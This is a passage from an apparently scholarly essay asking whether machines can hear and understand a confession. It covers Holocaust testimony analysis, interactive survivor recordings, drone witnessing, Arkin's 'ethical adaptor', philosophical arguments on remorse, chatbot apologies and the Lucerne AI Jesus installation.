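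Presner wants the triplets to lead people to parts of a testimony they would otherwise never hear, and he doesn't claim that the triplets understand anything. His essay imagines an ethical database that would also help users find silences, stutters and doubts, allow several competing vocabularies, and let listeners add their own tags. Even then, he writes, no database would capture the "surplus of meaning", so nobody would ever be done listening. In *Ethics of the Algorithm* (2024), the book that grew out of this work, he tries to reconcile the duty to listen to individuals with methods that analyse a whole archive. In the lecture, he insisted that tools must link back to their sources and that human judgement remains the key.

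Presner is cautious about such tools because they "can turn people into data or numbers", as he says in *How digital humanities can enhance understanding of Holocaust testimonies* (Jacobo, 2024). *Listening after the end* (Burzlaff, 2025), a review of Presner's book, reports his example of Jacobus Lentz, whose precise identity-card system in the occupied Netherlands helped the Germans deport more than 100,000 Jews. But Presner's team also used triplets to gather over two thousand fragments about Mala Zimetbaum, whom other Auschwitz prisoners remembered but who never recorded a testimony herself. The same technique of sorting people's lives into fields served murder in one case and remembrance in the other because people meant to use the results differently.

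### Keydar's model of narrative arcs

Renana Keydar heads a laboratory for the computational analysis of Holocaust testimonies at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In the Alfred Landecker Foundation's *Listening to Holocaust Testimonies in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, she says that her team's language model "doesn't merely process testimony — it listens to it". She objects to methods that cut testimonies into isolated units. Her approach, which she calls "distant listening", aims to follow how each story unfolds while comparing thousands of them.

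*Identifying Narrative Patterns and Outliers in Holocaust Testimonies Using Topic Modeling* (Ifergan, Keydar and colleagues, 2024) tracks how topics change over the course of 1,000 English-language testimonies from the Shoah Foundation, averaging 23,000 words each. The researchers divided the testimonies into sections of questions and answers. A general-purpose language model turned each section into a vector, and an algorithm grouped similar vectors into 58 topics. An expert named each topic based on its most characteristic words. The researchers then divided each testimony into 15 equal parts and calculated how much of each part belonged to each topic.

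The typical testimony begins with the survivor's name and family, then covers school, religion and life before the war. The middle varies much more, and ghettos, camps, hunger and liberation each take up a modest share of it. Near the end, survivors show family photographs and talk about emigration, work and marriage. Survivors who were children during the Holocaust talk more about food and childhood memories in the middle parts, while those who were adults talk more about work, marriage and news of the war. Men talk more about the army, and women more about births and parents.

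The method can also pick out testimonies that don't fit their group. The researchers first find the topics that are especially typical of one group at a given point in the story. A t-value measures how clearly the groups differ there. To check whether a child survivor's testimony resembles an adult's, they calculate

score = Σ (topic share × t-value, for adults' typical topics) − Σ (topic share × t-value, for children's typical topics).

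Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of the eighth part of a child survivor's testimony is about work, a topic typical of adults in that part, with a t-value of 5. This adds 0.5 to the testimony's score. If another 20% of that part is about food, a topic typical of children, with a t-value of 4, this subtracts 0.8. The total is −0.3, which suggests the testimony is ordinary for its group. A high positive score would mark it as an outlier that somebody might want to watch.

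Some of the findings are unsurprising. Ifergan and colleagues acknowledge this about interviews opening with introductions, though it is reassuring that the model detected the pattern. The typical arc also partly reflects the Foundation's guidelines, which encouraged interviewers to ask about life before the war. The outlier score is more useful, but it finds unusual mixtures of topics rather than unusual events. Jacoby's dozen sentences about the swimming pool would most likely be absorbed into a longer section about the camp. The topics would also be the same whether Laub's witness had said one chimney or four, whereas Laub had a reason for thinking the number mattered little.

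Testimonies no longer have to be split into sections. *Unsupervised Location Mapping for Narrative Corpora* (2025), a later paper from Keydar's group, used a small version of GPT-4o to extract survivors' journeys from whole testimonies. Newer models could presumably follow a story much more closely than the 58 topics do.

Keydar uses "listening" to mean honouring a testimony as a human story and recognising the person in it, which describes her team's intention better than what its software does. An invented testimony that covered the usual topics in the usual order would score as perfectly typical, because the calculation does not depend on anyone having lived through the events or chosen to tell them. The researchers use the software to help them listen, much as a doctor uses a stethoscope. They know that a person is speaking, and they can watch the testimony that the score identifies as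 an outlier.

### Asking a recorded survivor a question

Dimensions in Testimony, which the Shoah Foundation developed in the early 2010s, lets the public ask the questions. *AI-mediated Holocaust survivor testimony and historical consciousness* (Leask and Nally, 2026) describes how it works. A film crew records a survivor answering about 1,000 questions. When a museum visitor later puts a question to the survivor on a life-sized screen, software compares the question with the recorded material and plays the answer that seems to fit best. Burzlaff calls the technique keyword-matching, while Leask and Nally call it semantic matching, which would also catch questions worded differently. In either case, the system selects a recorded answer rather than composing one.

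The software's role ends when the clip starts. The visitor then hears words a real person chose to describe their own experience, and can believe them, doubt them or be ashamed of having asked. If hearing testimony brings a duty to carry it forward, as Presner says of people who watch survivors on video, then the visitor can take on that duty and the software doesn't have to. Presner also defends the project by arguing that the answers are still the survivor's own. That seems right, and it makes the system much less troubling than a program that writes a survivor's lines.

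The software, rather than the survivor, matches answers to visitors' questions. Suppose a visitor asks, "Did you ever forgive them?" and the software plays a reply the survivor gave to "Do you hate Germans today?" She would seem to have forgiven, or refused to forgive, people she was never asked about. Her words would be genuine, but she would not have told the visitor what he thinks she did. If he felt misled, his complaint would be against the museum or the programmers rather than her.

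Lee objects even to a system that makes no such mistakes. He thinks that choosing an answer for a survivor means speaking for her, and that it invites visitors to judge how well the trick works when they should be listening. He compares this to perpetrators judging who was authentically human, which goes too far, since the visitors are judging the software. His better argument comes from his own family. His grandmother testified at the German trial of an SS officer in 1965, talked to her daughter's picture in 1977, recorded an interview for the Shoah Foundation in 1998, and spoke to him when he was a teenager in 2013. The testimonies differed because she was a different age each time and had a different listener. A system built to answer anyone at any time has to smooth over such differences.

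A survivor who answers a thousand questions for future museum visitors is also addressing someone, even if only as the writer of an open letter does. Lee's argument shows that this kind of testimony shouldn't replace the others, but not that visitors cannot hear it as testimony.

Recent research suggests that how visitors engage with recorded testimony depends a good deal on the people around them. Leask and Nally interviewed eight staff members at the Sydney Jewish Museum, where visitors can question recordings of local survivors. The staff explain how the system works and what it is for, give a short biography of the survivor, and help visitors think of questions. Leask and Nally conclude that without this help, visitors may ask superficial or inappropriate questions. Eight interviews are a small basis, and museum staff might be expected to consider their own work indispensable. Still,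 what the staff do is closer to what Laub asked of a listener than anything the software does.

Good questions matter because a recording plays only when a visitor asks for it. Burzlaff reports that the most conflicted answers often go unplayed, either because no visitor thinks of the question or because the system fails to match it to the recording. In an ordinary interview, a survivor could bring up these subjects without being asked.

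A generative *digital duplicate* would not be limited to a fixed set of clips, because it could compose new speech in a survivor's manner. Burzlaff tried a chatbot posing as Anne Frank and found its replies fluent, often emotionally attuned and frequently made up. One framework for judging duplicates, the Minimally Viable Permissibility Principle, has five conditions: the person consented, the duplicate does some good, users know what it is, its makers have reduced the risk of harm, and the occasion does not call for the real person's presence. Anne Frank cannot consent, but the last condition would be a problem even with a willing survivor. If testimony requires a person to vouch for her own words, she cannot testify through a sentence that a program composed after her death.

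### Drones as witnesses

In *Nonhuman Witnessing* (2024), the media scholar Michael Richardson rejects the assumption that only people can witness. The book begins with an American attack in Afghanistan on 21 February 2010. A Predator drone filmed three vehicles in Uruzgan province, and analysts and commanders far away argued over the images on their screens. They took the indistinct figures for "military-aged males", and helicopters fired missiles at the convoy. The Pentagon later counted sixteen dead, including three children, and villagers counted twenty-three.

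Richardson counts the survivors and the drone crew as witnesses, along with the drone, its sensors and data links, and the blood-soaked ground. Most accounts would treat the nonhuman witnesses as evidence for people to interpret. He argues that calling them witnesses gives people a finer understanding of events and makes possible a different kind of politics, which he thinks human witnessing alone can no longer provide.

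He is right that the equipment did more than supply neutral evidence. The infrared camera turned people into glowing shapes, and the crew made out women and then children only after the strike, when they switched to colour video. To understand the killings, one has to understand how the camera changed the picture, but that would be equally true if the camera were only a bad source of evidence.

It is harder to establish whether Richardson's witnesses are answerable. Richardson writes that witnessing "produces responsibility", but a photograph of a massacre can give everyone who sees it a responsibility to act without being responsible for anything itself. ASAP/J's *Review of Michael Richardson’s Nonhuman Witnessing* explains that witnessing, unlike observation, demands response and address. It also reports his view that a military algorithm that detects an activity, classes it as a threat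 and recommends violence is both witness and perpetrator. Calling the algorithm a perpetrator may mean that it helps to cause deaths, which is also true of a missile. It may instead mean that the victims' families could hold the algorithm to account, but it is hard to imagine a way of doing so that didn't lead to the people who built or used it.

Richardson's thesis mostly does not address confession. He extends the role of the eyewitness, who registers an event, to things that register events very well. That may be a useful way to write about war. But when someone says "I told them where my brother was hiding," the event has already left traces, and the speaker wants a hearer who can be asked what they did with the knowledge.

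Laub's starting point was that an event can be extensively documented and still lack a witness. The Uruzgan strike left drone video and a military investigation report of more than two thousand pages. The American Civil Liberties Union had to file a freedom-of-information request before the public could read the report and ask anyone to account for its contents.

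## Guilt programmed into a machine

When the crew watching Uruzgan finally made out women and children on their screens, they may have felt guilty, but nothing changed in the drone. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought something in an armed robot should change. *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) describes a prototype that uses guilt to alter a robot's behaviour while it operates. Arkin and Ulam tried it on battlefield missions but thought similar methods could work in elderly care.

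Arkin chose guilt because psychologists connect it with constructive change. A guilty person condemns something he did and tries to do better, whereas an ashamed person condemns himself. Arkin did not claim to have modelled remorse. *Moral Emotions for Robots* lists it with compassion, empathy and sympathy among the emotions he hoped to add later, particularly for robots that look after children or old people.

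### The ethical adaptor

The adaptor works alongside a *governor*, a program that checks each proposed attack against rules drawn from the laws of war. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe a simulation in which a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it may fire. The governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. The calculation doesn't include the soldiers' grief, and this rule would not have protected them at a funeral in an open field.

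The adaptor deals with harm that the governor failed to prevent. Before firing, the robot estimates the damage. Afterwards it compares the estimate with what its sensors and people on the ground report about noncombatant casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian property. The guilt value rises if, for any of these,

actual damage − expected damage > tolerance.

The designers can set the tolerance for noncombatant casualties at zero, so that one unexpected casualty is enough. Criticism from operators also raises the value. The size of each increase is

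guilt added = a × (β − θ),

where β is a weighted total of what went wrong and θ is a threshold that someone sets for the robot before the mission. The factor a lies between 0 and 1 and gets smaller as the mission becomes more important.

Arkin and colleagues adapted this formula from the psychologists Smits and De Boeck, who used it to calculate how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation. The psychologists' model includes whether people think they are responsible, worry about what they did and want to make amends. The adaptor replaces these factors with casualties and damage.

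In the main worked example, a drone drops a guided bomb after estimating that it will harm no civilians. Ground forces then find two dead noncombatants, and a nearby building is badly damaged. Arkin and colleagues stress that all their figures are arbitrary placeholders.

| Component | Amount | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| Noncombatant casualties | 2 | 1 | 2 |
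| Noncombatant casualties beyond what military necessity allowed | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Structural damage beyond what military necessity allowed | 1 | 25 | 25 |

The 1s in the last two rows mean the estimate was too low by one level. The products add up to 77, and the example leaves θ out. The mission has medium importance, so a is 0.75, and the guilt value rises by 0.75 × 77 = 57.75. The maximum is 100.

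Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, which is lowest for the most destructive weapons. A guilt value of 57.75 is over the threshold for guided bombs, so the adaptor switches them off. The drone attacks its next target with missiles and kills more noncombatants than estimated. This raises the guilt value to the maximum, and the adaptor disables every remaining weapon, although the drone can still fly reconnaissance.

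The guilt value can't fall during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor and explicitly takes responsibility for the override. Without an override, the weapons stay off until people have reviewed the mission. Arkin and colleagues also planned to use the review to give the robot new prohibitions, but had not yet built that part.

They say that "guilt" refers to a variable and that the robot feels nothing. They defend the robot by arguing that one able to lay down its weapons after unexpected events is better than one that can't. This argument is hard to fault as a case for a safety device.

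The adaptor is an odd model of guilt because it responds mainly to bad estimates. The two deaths themselves contribute only 1.5 of the 57.75 points. If the drone's estimate had included both deaths and the damaged building, there would have been no excess over the estimate, and the value would not have risen. With the same two people dead, the increase would have been 77 points on an unimportant mission and 38.5 on a very important one.

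Arkin and colleagues wanted guilt to result only from unintentional effects, since the governor is supposed to stop the robot from doing wrong on purpose. But people often confess to things they did on purpose. Suppose one person told the pursuers where his brother was hiding because he thought they would only send him home, and another sold the address knowing they would shoot the brother. By the adaptor's rule, the first would be guilty and the second would not, because he expected the harm.

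### Guilt as a cost

The adaptor takes something away from the robot after a mistake. Evolutionary game theorists have studied a similar arrangement, partly because human guilt is hard to explain by natural selection. Guilt-prone people behave well even when nobody would catch them, and they sometimes punish themselves, so it isn't obvious why they would leave more descendants than other people.

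Suppose two players each choose whether to cooperate in a game with invented payoffs. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cheat gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Now suppose one player is programmed with guilt, which subtracts 2.5 points whenever it cheats. Cheating a cooperator then brings that player 2.5 points, less than the 3 for cooperating. Cheating another cheat brings −1.5, less than the 0 for cooperating. Cooperating is therefore the guilt-prone player's better choice whatever the other does. But a player without guilt can score 5 points against it in every round, and if players copy whoever scores best, guilt will die out.

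Luís Moniz Pereira, The Anh Han and colleagues have looked for conditions in which guilt survives. In one of their models, each guilt-prone agent counts its own defections and penalises itself when the count reaches a threshold. When agents did this regardless of how their partners dealt with guilt, guiltless agents took over. Cooperation could thrive when agents penalised themselves only if their partners were also willing to. More recently, Theodor Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han simulated populations in which agents interact only with their neighbours in a grid or network. Guilt spread under a wider range of penalty sizes in these populations than in one where everyone meets everyone. Even agents that penalised themselves regardless of their partners could survive, because they formed clusters that protected them from exploiters.

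*Guilt for Non-Humans*, also from Pereira's group, applies the idea to confession. Private confession and atonement impose a burden, such as prayers or fees, which makes people less likely to give in to temptation again. The paper also discusses the economist Robert Frank's suggestion that people can trust someone's promises more if they know that person is prone to guilt.

This would improve on the promise from Searle's room. If a program verifiably lost something whenever it leaked a secret, the speaker would have a reason to rely on its "I won't tell anyone". But a tenant's deposit gives a landlord the same kind of reason to rely on the tenant, and it doesn't show that the tenant cares about the flat. Guilt that depends on the partner's guilt is stranger still. We would not think much of a man who was sorry for betraying his brother only when he was around people who were sorry for their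 own betrayals.

### Remorse for a particular person

Raimond Gaita's account of remorse starts with the people the adaptor records as the number 2. In his book *Good and Evil*, he treats remorse as a way of understanding what one has done, not as an emotional reaction to it. *Evil*, a blog commentary on the book, quotes his description of a murderer "haunted by the particular being that he murdered". The murderer must have that person in mind, because a human being is always somebody in particular. A man who could regret only the loss of "a human life" would not yet have understood what he did.

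Remorse differs from wishing one had acted otherwise. The blogger does not regret divorcing his first wife, which he thinks was better for both of them, but he feels remorse for the pain he caused her in the process.

The adaptor's guilt value would be the same if the bomb had killed two different people. An engineer could have the robot store the victims' names and faces and retrieve them whenever it approached a similar village. The robot would then behave in some of the ways a haunted person does. But Gaita thinks the victim has to become real to the wrongdoer as another perspective on the world, and it is hard to see how retrieving a file could do that.

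The blogger doubts that murderers and rapists are haunted very often, and suspects that a rape haunts the victim more than the rapist. He is probably right, but this shows only that remorse is rare. People who hear a confession are a harder problem for Gaita. The friend who hears this one did not betray the brother and has nothing to feel remorse for. If remorse were the only way to learn what it is to wrong someone, the friend could not learn it from this confession.

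But Gaita allows two other ways, through conversation and through the example of good people. The friend may come to understand the betrayal from how the speaker talks about it. A machine can take part in something that at least looks like conversation, so its defender needs to know what a person can bring to a conversation and a machine cannot.

### Sparrow's argument from a life

In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who attended Gaita's seminars, imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, the father's organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps well that night.

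Sparrow thinks most readers will find this a caricature of moral reasoning. He compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out compound interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a good mechanic decide what is wrong with his car. Brian and Charles aren't being shallow, because anyone competent could make their decisions for them. Adam's decision, however, remains his own, and if it turns out badly, any remorse will be about what *he* did.

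The comparison is convincing, but it hardly depends on the app. Adam would have been just as shallow if he had telephoned a wise uncle and obeyed him without thinking. The case shows that Adam cannot hand his decision to anybody, but it doesn't show how much the app understands.

Sparrow's next step does distinguish the uncle from the app. He argues that moral advice gets part of its weight from the adviser. Some people can "stand behind" their words because of how they have lived and how seriously they speak. A sentence that is profound from someone we morally admire can be banal on a tea towel. Machines have no lives that could show whether they understand what is at stake, and they lack expressive faces and bodies. Sparrow concludes that nothing could distinguish a wise machine from a foolish one, so neither word applies to machines.

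Suppose a friend answers a confession with, "You were frightened. Anyone might have told them." From someone who once held out under interrogation, these words could change how the man who confessed sees the rest of his life. From someone who has never been in danger, they may sound too easy, and from a chatbot they are close to words printed on a tea towel. An anonymous letter from a prison can move a reader who knows nothing about its author, but the reader assumes a person wrote it and might feel cheated on learning that a program did.

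The argument is about what a hearer can say in return, though, and a hearer could fully understand a confession and keep quiet. The claim that nothing distinguishes a wise machine from a foolish one is also doubtful, since people who use several chatbots for months form views about which gives better advice on a quarrel. Sparrow would call this a judgement of reliability rather than wisdom. He may be right, but if only creatures with lives can be wise, his conclusion about machines follows from his definition of wisdom.

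Finally, Sparrow writes that a machine could feel remorse only if it made sense to us that guilt could blight its life, that forgiveness could transform it, or that we might pity it for having become a wrongdoer. We would also need to be able to tell its real remorse from false remorse. We usually see sorrow in other people's faces rather than infer it from evidence, but Sparrow argues that no amount of output from a machine will remove the doubt about what is going on inside it.

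Human faces can also mislead, as judges who give lighter sentences for remorse must know. Sparrow admits that a machine might overcome the doubt if it had a sufficiently expressive body and lived alongside us, but he suspects that we would then be unsure whether it was a machine. His title is therefore a weaker claim than it seems, because a future artificial creature could feel remorse as long as we no longer called it a machine.

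His argument is stronger for the machines that exist. The adaptor can take away a robot's bombs, but losing them isn't bad for the robot. An operator can restore the weapons and clear the value, and nobody would call this forgiveness. The people with standing to forgive would be the relatives of the dead, and the design gives them no way to affect the value.

### Whether understanding a wrong needs feeling

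Sparrow's argument relies on a life and a body, but other sceptics think feeling is what matters. Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies". In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves just like a person but has no experiences. Véliz's zombies pursue moral goals without ever having felt pleasure, pain or guilt. She doesn't require a moral agent to have felt every kind of pain, only to have some sense of what pain and pleasure are.

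Raffaele Rodogno makes a related claim, that someone without moral emotions would miss part of what "morally wrong" means. He compares this person to a blind woman with a device that gives her the frequency of the light coming from everything she touches. She can work out most of what sighted people know about colours, but she can't fully grasp why one colour calms people and another excites them, because that depends on how the colours look.

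Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, answers both. The blind woman can learn that blue calms people, and even why, so it would be odd to say she has no concept of colour. Semler adds that someone who has never been a refugee can still see why it matters that another person is one. Cillian may understand disloyalty better after a friend betrays him, but he already knew enough about it to avoid being disloyal himself.

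Semler also warns against trusting one's own experience too much. If Mel concludes from having been sad that she knows what depression is like, a depressed friend could reasonably object. Margalit borrowed from Wittgenstein the idea that we grasp a terrible wrong by connecting it with our own much smaller experience. Semler's warning is a good reply, because the connection sometimes gives us false confidence.

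But all these people have felt something, as Semler acknowledges. *Are current AIs moral agents?*, a student examination essay, tries to remove feeling altogether. A man called Joe has a treatment that permanently ends his capacity for pleasure and pain, and he eventually forgets ever having felt either. He still knows that people want to avoid pain, and the essay claims that he understands someone who tells him about theirs. But Joe's understanding may come from the years when he did feel pain, which a program has never had.

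Semler calls her claim partly speculative because no creature is known to have moral understanding without consciousness. She argues that her opponents must explain what a minimal experience of pain adds for someone who already knows that pain is bad, whom it harms and how badly. She describes a zombie that has injured somebody, can explain why that was wrong and offers compensation. She sees no clear reason not to hold it responsible.

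Semler may well be right about responsibility, but a witness may need more. She quotes the philosopher Lidal Dror, who argues that what really matters is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, "rather than what exactly the hurt feels like". That is often enough for deciding what we owe an injured person. But someone who confesses to betraying a brother may want the hearer to understand exactly what it feels like. Semler accepts that her nonconscious agent might lack a rich conception of what makes an act wrong, so it could be fit to be a moral agent and still be a poor witness.

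A machine's defender can also question whether guilt has to be a feeling. The philosopher Anand Vaidya argues that some emotions consist in judgements. If guilt is one of them, a machine that could judge "I wronged him" might have it without feeling anything. But a man who sold his brother's address and never felt bad about it could sincerely make the same judgement. To deny that this man has the emotion of guilt, a defender of the theory has to add that the judgement must matter to the person who makes it, which reopens the question of whether guilt requires feeling.

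The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will need some internal state that prompts them to correct the representations behind their mistakes, such as taking a civilian for a combatant. It calls this state "machine guilt" and compares it to the way humans care about having done wrong.

Such a state would be useful, but the definition covers too much. A spam filter that adjusts itself after blocking a wedding invitation meets it, because the filter has an internal state that prompts it to revise its representations. Calling that state guilt would tell us nothing new about the filter. The definition also excludes Arkin's prototype, which restricts the robot's weapons but doesn't correct the estimates that went wrong. Language models have richer representations of guilt than either, but they use them mainly to predict what characters will say and do.

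### Confessing to someone who feels no guilt

Some people apparently feel little or no guilt, and philosophers have used psychopathy to test whether moral understanding depends on such feelings. They often distinguish *cognitive empathy* (working out what another person feels) from *affective empathy* (sharing some of that feeling). According to the research Semler cites, psychopaths have plenty of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy, and autistic people have the reverse.

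The philosopher Elisa Aaltola concludes that moral agency requires affective empathy. Semler doesn't think the evidence shows this. Psychopaths may understand morality without caring about it, which would make them bad moral agents rather than not moral agents at all. If they aren't moral agents, this might be because they are also poor at governing their own behaviour.

Experiments haven't settled whether psychopaths know right from wrong. In the 1990s the psychologist James Blair found that psychopathic offenders, unlike other offenders, failed to distinguish acts that harm people from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl later suspected that prisoners might be calling everything seriously wrong to make a good impression. They told their participants how many of the listed acts other people considered wrong even without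 a rule against them, so exaggerating no longer helped. In this test, participants' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they told the two kinds of act apart.

Suppose the speaker tells a psychopathic cellmate, "I told them where my brother was hiding." The cellmate knows what happened and recognises a confession. He may sense very accurately how ashamed the speaker is, and use that shame to get cigarettes out of him for months. If he repeats the story in the yard, others can blame the speaker. It would be strange to say that the cellmate hasn't understood, since his blackmail depends on understanding, but he is plainly the wrong man to confess to.

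The example favours the machine's defender, since a hearer can apparently understand a good deal of a confession without sharing any of its pain. But a psychopath, unlike a moral zombie, can be hurt, frightened or betrayed himself, and he may use that knowledge to work out what would hurt the speaker. His case therefore can't show that a hearer who had never felt anything would understand as much. It also shows that the speaker wants more from a hearer than understanding, because the cellmate understands quite well and is dangerous for that reason.

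### When a chatbot says sorry

Suppose the speaker types the confession to a chatbot instead, and the text leaks. The chatbot writes, "I'm sorry. I should have kept that private." In the 2025 paper *Chatbot apologies*, P. D. Magnus, Alessandra Buccella and Jason D'Cruz argue that such sentences cannot serve the purposes of an apology, which are to express remorse, take responsibility and repair trust. A chatbot produces the words because people say such things, and the three philosophers doubt that it is the kind of speaker or moral agent that can apologise. They call chatbot apologies "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk produced without concern for whether it is true.

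Part of their case is easy to confirm. A person who sincerely apologises intends to act differently. When a chatbot apologises and says it has learned from the mistake, the second claim is usually false once the conversation has ended, because its weights haven't changed.

A defender could reply that people often accept apologies from someone who feels no remorse. A clerk who signs a railway's letter about a cancelled train did not cancel it and probably isn't sorry. The letter still works as an apology if the railway takes responsibility and pays the refund. A company could likewise declare that its chatbot apologises on its behalf, compensate people and fix the fault. The company would then be taking responsibility through the chatbot's words, which might restore some trust, whatever goes on in the model.

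This reply works well for cancelled trains, and it could improve how companies handle their chatbots' mistakes. But it works by treating the chatbot as a means of delivering the company's apology. The person who typed the confession would have that apology, and might still want to know whether anyone at the company had read what he wrote about his brother and was sorry that it got out.

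## The AI in a Lucerne confessional

From 23 August to 20 October 2024, visitors to Peter's Chapel, a Catholic chapel in Lucerne, could enter the confessional and talk to a computer that played Jesus. The chapel created the installation, "Deus in Machina", with the Immersive Realities Research Lab at the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts. The lab writes in *Deus in machina* that it wanted to start a discussion about the limits of technology in religion, and it asks whether people can entrust existential questions to a machine and accept its answers.

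Behind the lattice screen, where a priest would usually sit, a monitor showed a long-haired young man in a black sweater. His looks were based partly on those of Philipp Haslbauer, the IT specialist who built the system. Haslbauer explained in ABC News' *Swiss 'AI Jesus' project to bridge digital and the divine* that it combined three existing products. OpenAI's Whisper recognized the visitor's speech, the company's language model GPT-4o composed a reply, and an avatar program from HeyGen supplied the face and voice. A green light signaled when to speak, and a red light came on while the avatar answered. Haslbauer added no special safeguards because GPT-4o seemed to handle controversial topics fairly well.

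The team anonymously transcribed about 900 conversations, some with repeat visitors. Visitors asked about true love, the afterlife, loneliness, war and the existence of God, and some raised sexual abuse in the Catholic Church or its position on homosexuality. Most described themselves as Christians, though atheists, Muslims and Buddhists came too. Marco Schmid, the chapel theologian who led the project, said people talked to the avatar seriously.

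stol.it's *Mit dem KI-Jesus im Beichtstuhl* reports that 60 per cent of the 290 visitors who filled in a questionnaire afterwards felt religiously or spiritually stimulated. heise online's *Art experiment* reports that two thirds had a spiritual experience. Organ music can also give people such feelings, so neither figure is good evidence that the avatar understood anyone.

Schmid complained that the avatar fired off its answers without pauses. It often took a while to start answering, but only because the system needed time to produce the answer. But he had also heard sceptical theologians say that they might have been better pastors if they had spoken with as much calm and empathy as the avatar did.

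The organisers insisted that the installation was an artistic experiment and no substitute for confession to a priest. They had chosen the confessional for its intimacy but, according to heise online, asked visitors not to disclose anything private. If a visitor had still said "I told them where my brother was hiding", the sentence would probably have ended up in an anonymous transcript, for a study of the topics people bring to such a machine.

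### What the bishops ruled out

Two years later, the German bishops discussed AI at their autumn meeting in Fulda. On 30 September 2026, Cardinal Reinhard Marx of Munich said that sacraments take place only between human beings, never between a human being and a machine. Kathpress ran the headline *Deutsche Bischöfe schließen KI-Beichte aus* ("German bishops rule out AI confession"), but Marx's remark covers every sacrament.

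Sonntagsblatt's *Katholische Kirche dringt auf internationale Regulierung von KI* reports that Heiner Wilmer, who chairs the bishops' conference, said God became a body and not an intelligence. He thinks a body and a capacity for real empathy will continue to distinguish people from AI. Marx allowed that AI could serve as a medium for faith up to a point, but said nothing could replace caring for people, comforting them and listening to them. In May, the Deutsche Bischofskonferenz (2026) had welcomed *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, as a text about human beings as communal creatures who live by their relationships.

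OTS's *Erzbischof Lackner* (2026), a press release of 12 November, announces that Austria's bishops have adopted their first framework for the use of AI in the Church. The framework limits AI to a supporting role in preaching, worship and pastoral care, and forbids replacing pastoral conversations or rituals with it. The bishops' closing statement, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Bischofskonferenz bestellt ihren vielleicht letzten Mann als Generalsekretär*, applies the same limit to the celebration of the sacraments. The Austrian rule therefore also protects an ordinary talk with a pastor, which is closer than a sacrament to what visitors had in Lucerne. An installation like Lucerne's might still be allowed, since its organisers didn't intend it to replace anybody.

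Wilmer's reasons concern what a hearer is like, and they don't fully explain Marx's rule. A kind and perceptive woman who has nursed the dying for thirty years has a body and real empathy, but in Catholic teaching she can't absolve anyone, while a cold priest can. Rainer Liepold, a Protestant pastor who works online, argues about the hearer's mind without making any claim about who may give a sacrament. In Sonntagsblatt's *Pfarrer über KI*, he says that a bot feels nothing and isn't a real counterpart, and that people often want attention more than the best solution.

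### What absolution asks of a priest

The Code of Canon Law, which Pope John Paul II issued in 1983, sets out what the Catholic Church requires of a confessor. These requirements cover both his office and his understanding of the person confessing.

| Rule | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Only a priest can give absolution (canon 965). | Office |
| He also needs official permission, called a faculty, to hear confessions (canon 966). | Office |
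| He can't absolve his own partner in a sexual sin of that sin, unless the partner is in danger of death (canon 977). | Office, and his own part in the wrong |
| He should remember that he is both a judge and a physician (canon 978). | Both |
| He should ask questions with discretion, considering the penitent's age and condition (canon 979). | Understanding |
| He should not refuse or delay absolution if he has no doubt that the penitent is ready for it (canon 980). | Understanding |
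| He should set a penance that suits the sins and the person (canon 981). | Understanding |

A confessor who followed the last four rules would meet most of the conditions for understanding a confession as a witness does. He would have to understand what the speaker did, judge how serious it was, and distinguish remorse from a wish to get it over with. A program that asked how old the brother was and why the speaker had talked would do part of the same work.

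In an emergency, though, the Church can waive much of this. If a ship is sinking and there is no time to hear everyone, a priest may absolve all the passengers together without hearing their sins (canon 961), provided they are sorry and intend to confess their grave sins individually later. Even a priest without the faculty to hear confessions can absolve someone in danger of death (canon 976). But the Church cannot waive ordination, so a machine that understood every word could no more absolve someone than an unordained person could. The Church's refusal to let a machine absolve people therefore doesn't show whether the machine could understand them.

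Outside religion, too, understanding what someone did doesn't give a person the authority to acquit or forgive them. A law professor may understand a case better than the judge, but can't acquit the defendant. The friend across the table may understand perfectly why the speaker betrayed the brother, but if anyone can forgive the betrayal, it is the brother, and if he is dead, there may be nobody who can.

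### Recognising that someone is confessing

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished uttering a meaningful sentence from what the speaker does *in* uttering it, such as confessing, warning or promising, and from what the speaker brings about *by* uttering it, such as horrifying a friend. An actor who says the same sentence on stage does only the first of these in earnest, even if he horrifies the audience.

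Austin argued that to warn people, you must get them to hear you and take your words in the right sense. He called this *securing uptake*, and confession seems to need it too. He also described *misfires*, in which an act fails because, for instance, the wrong person performs it. If the Lucerne avatar had said "I absolve you", the absolution would have misfired, even if the system had clearly registered a confession.

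In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Mitchell Green and Jan Michel (2022) extend this idea of uptake to machines. They argue that to receive speech acts, a machine would at least have to be able to recognise that someone was performing a certain kind of speech act, such as a promise. People could then make commitments to some machines, and might come to have moral obligations to them.

Most of Green and Michel's argument concerns machines as speakers, but their account of belief is also useful for thinking about machines as hearers. They think we may reasonably credit a machine with the belief that a marble is in a bowl if it has an inner representation with that content, treats that representation as showing how the world is, can tell marbles from things like dice, and can infer that the marble isn't in the cup. A machine that believed "this man is confessing" would likewise have to tell confessing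 from boasting or reciting, and infer, for example, that he may not want his family to know. Green and Michel see no reason why such states must feel like anything. On their view, something could have beliefs and objectives without having any emotions or experiences.

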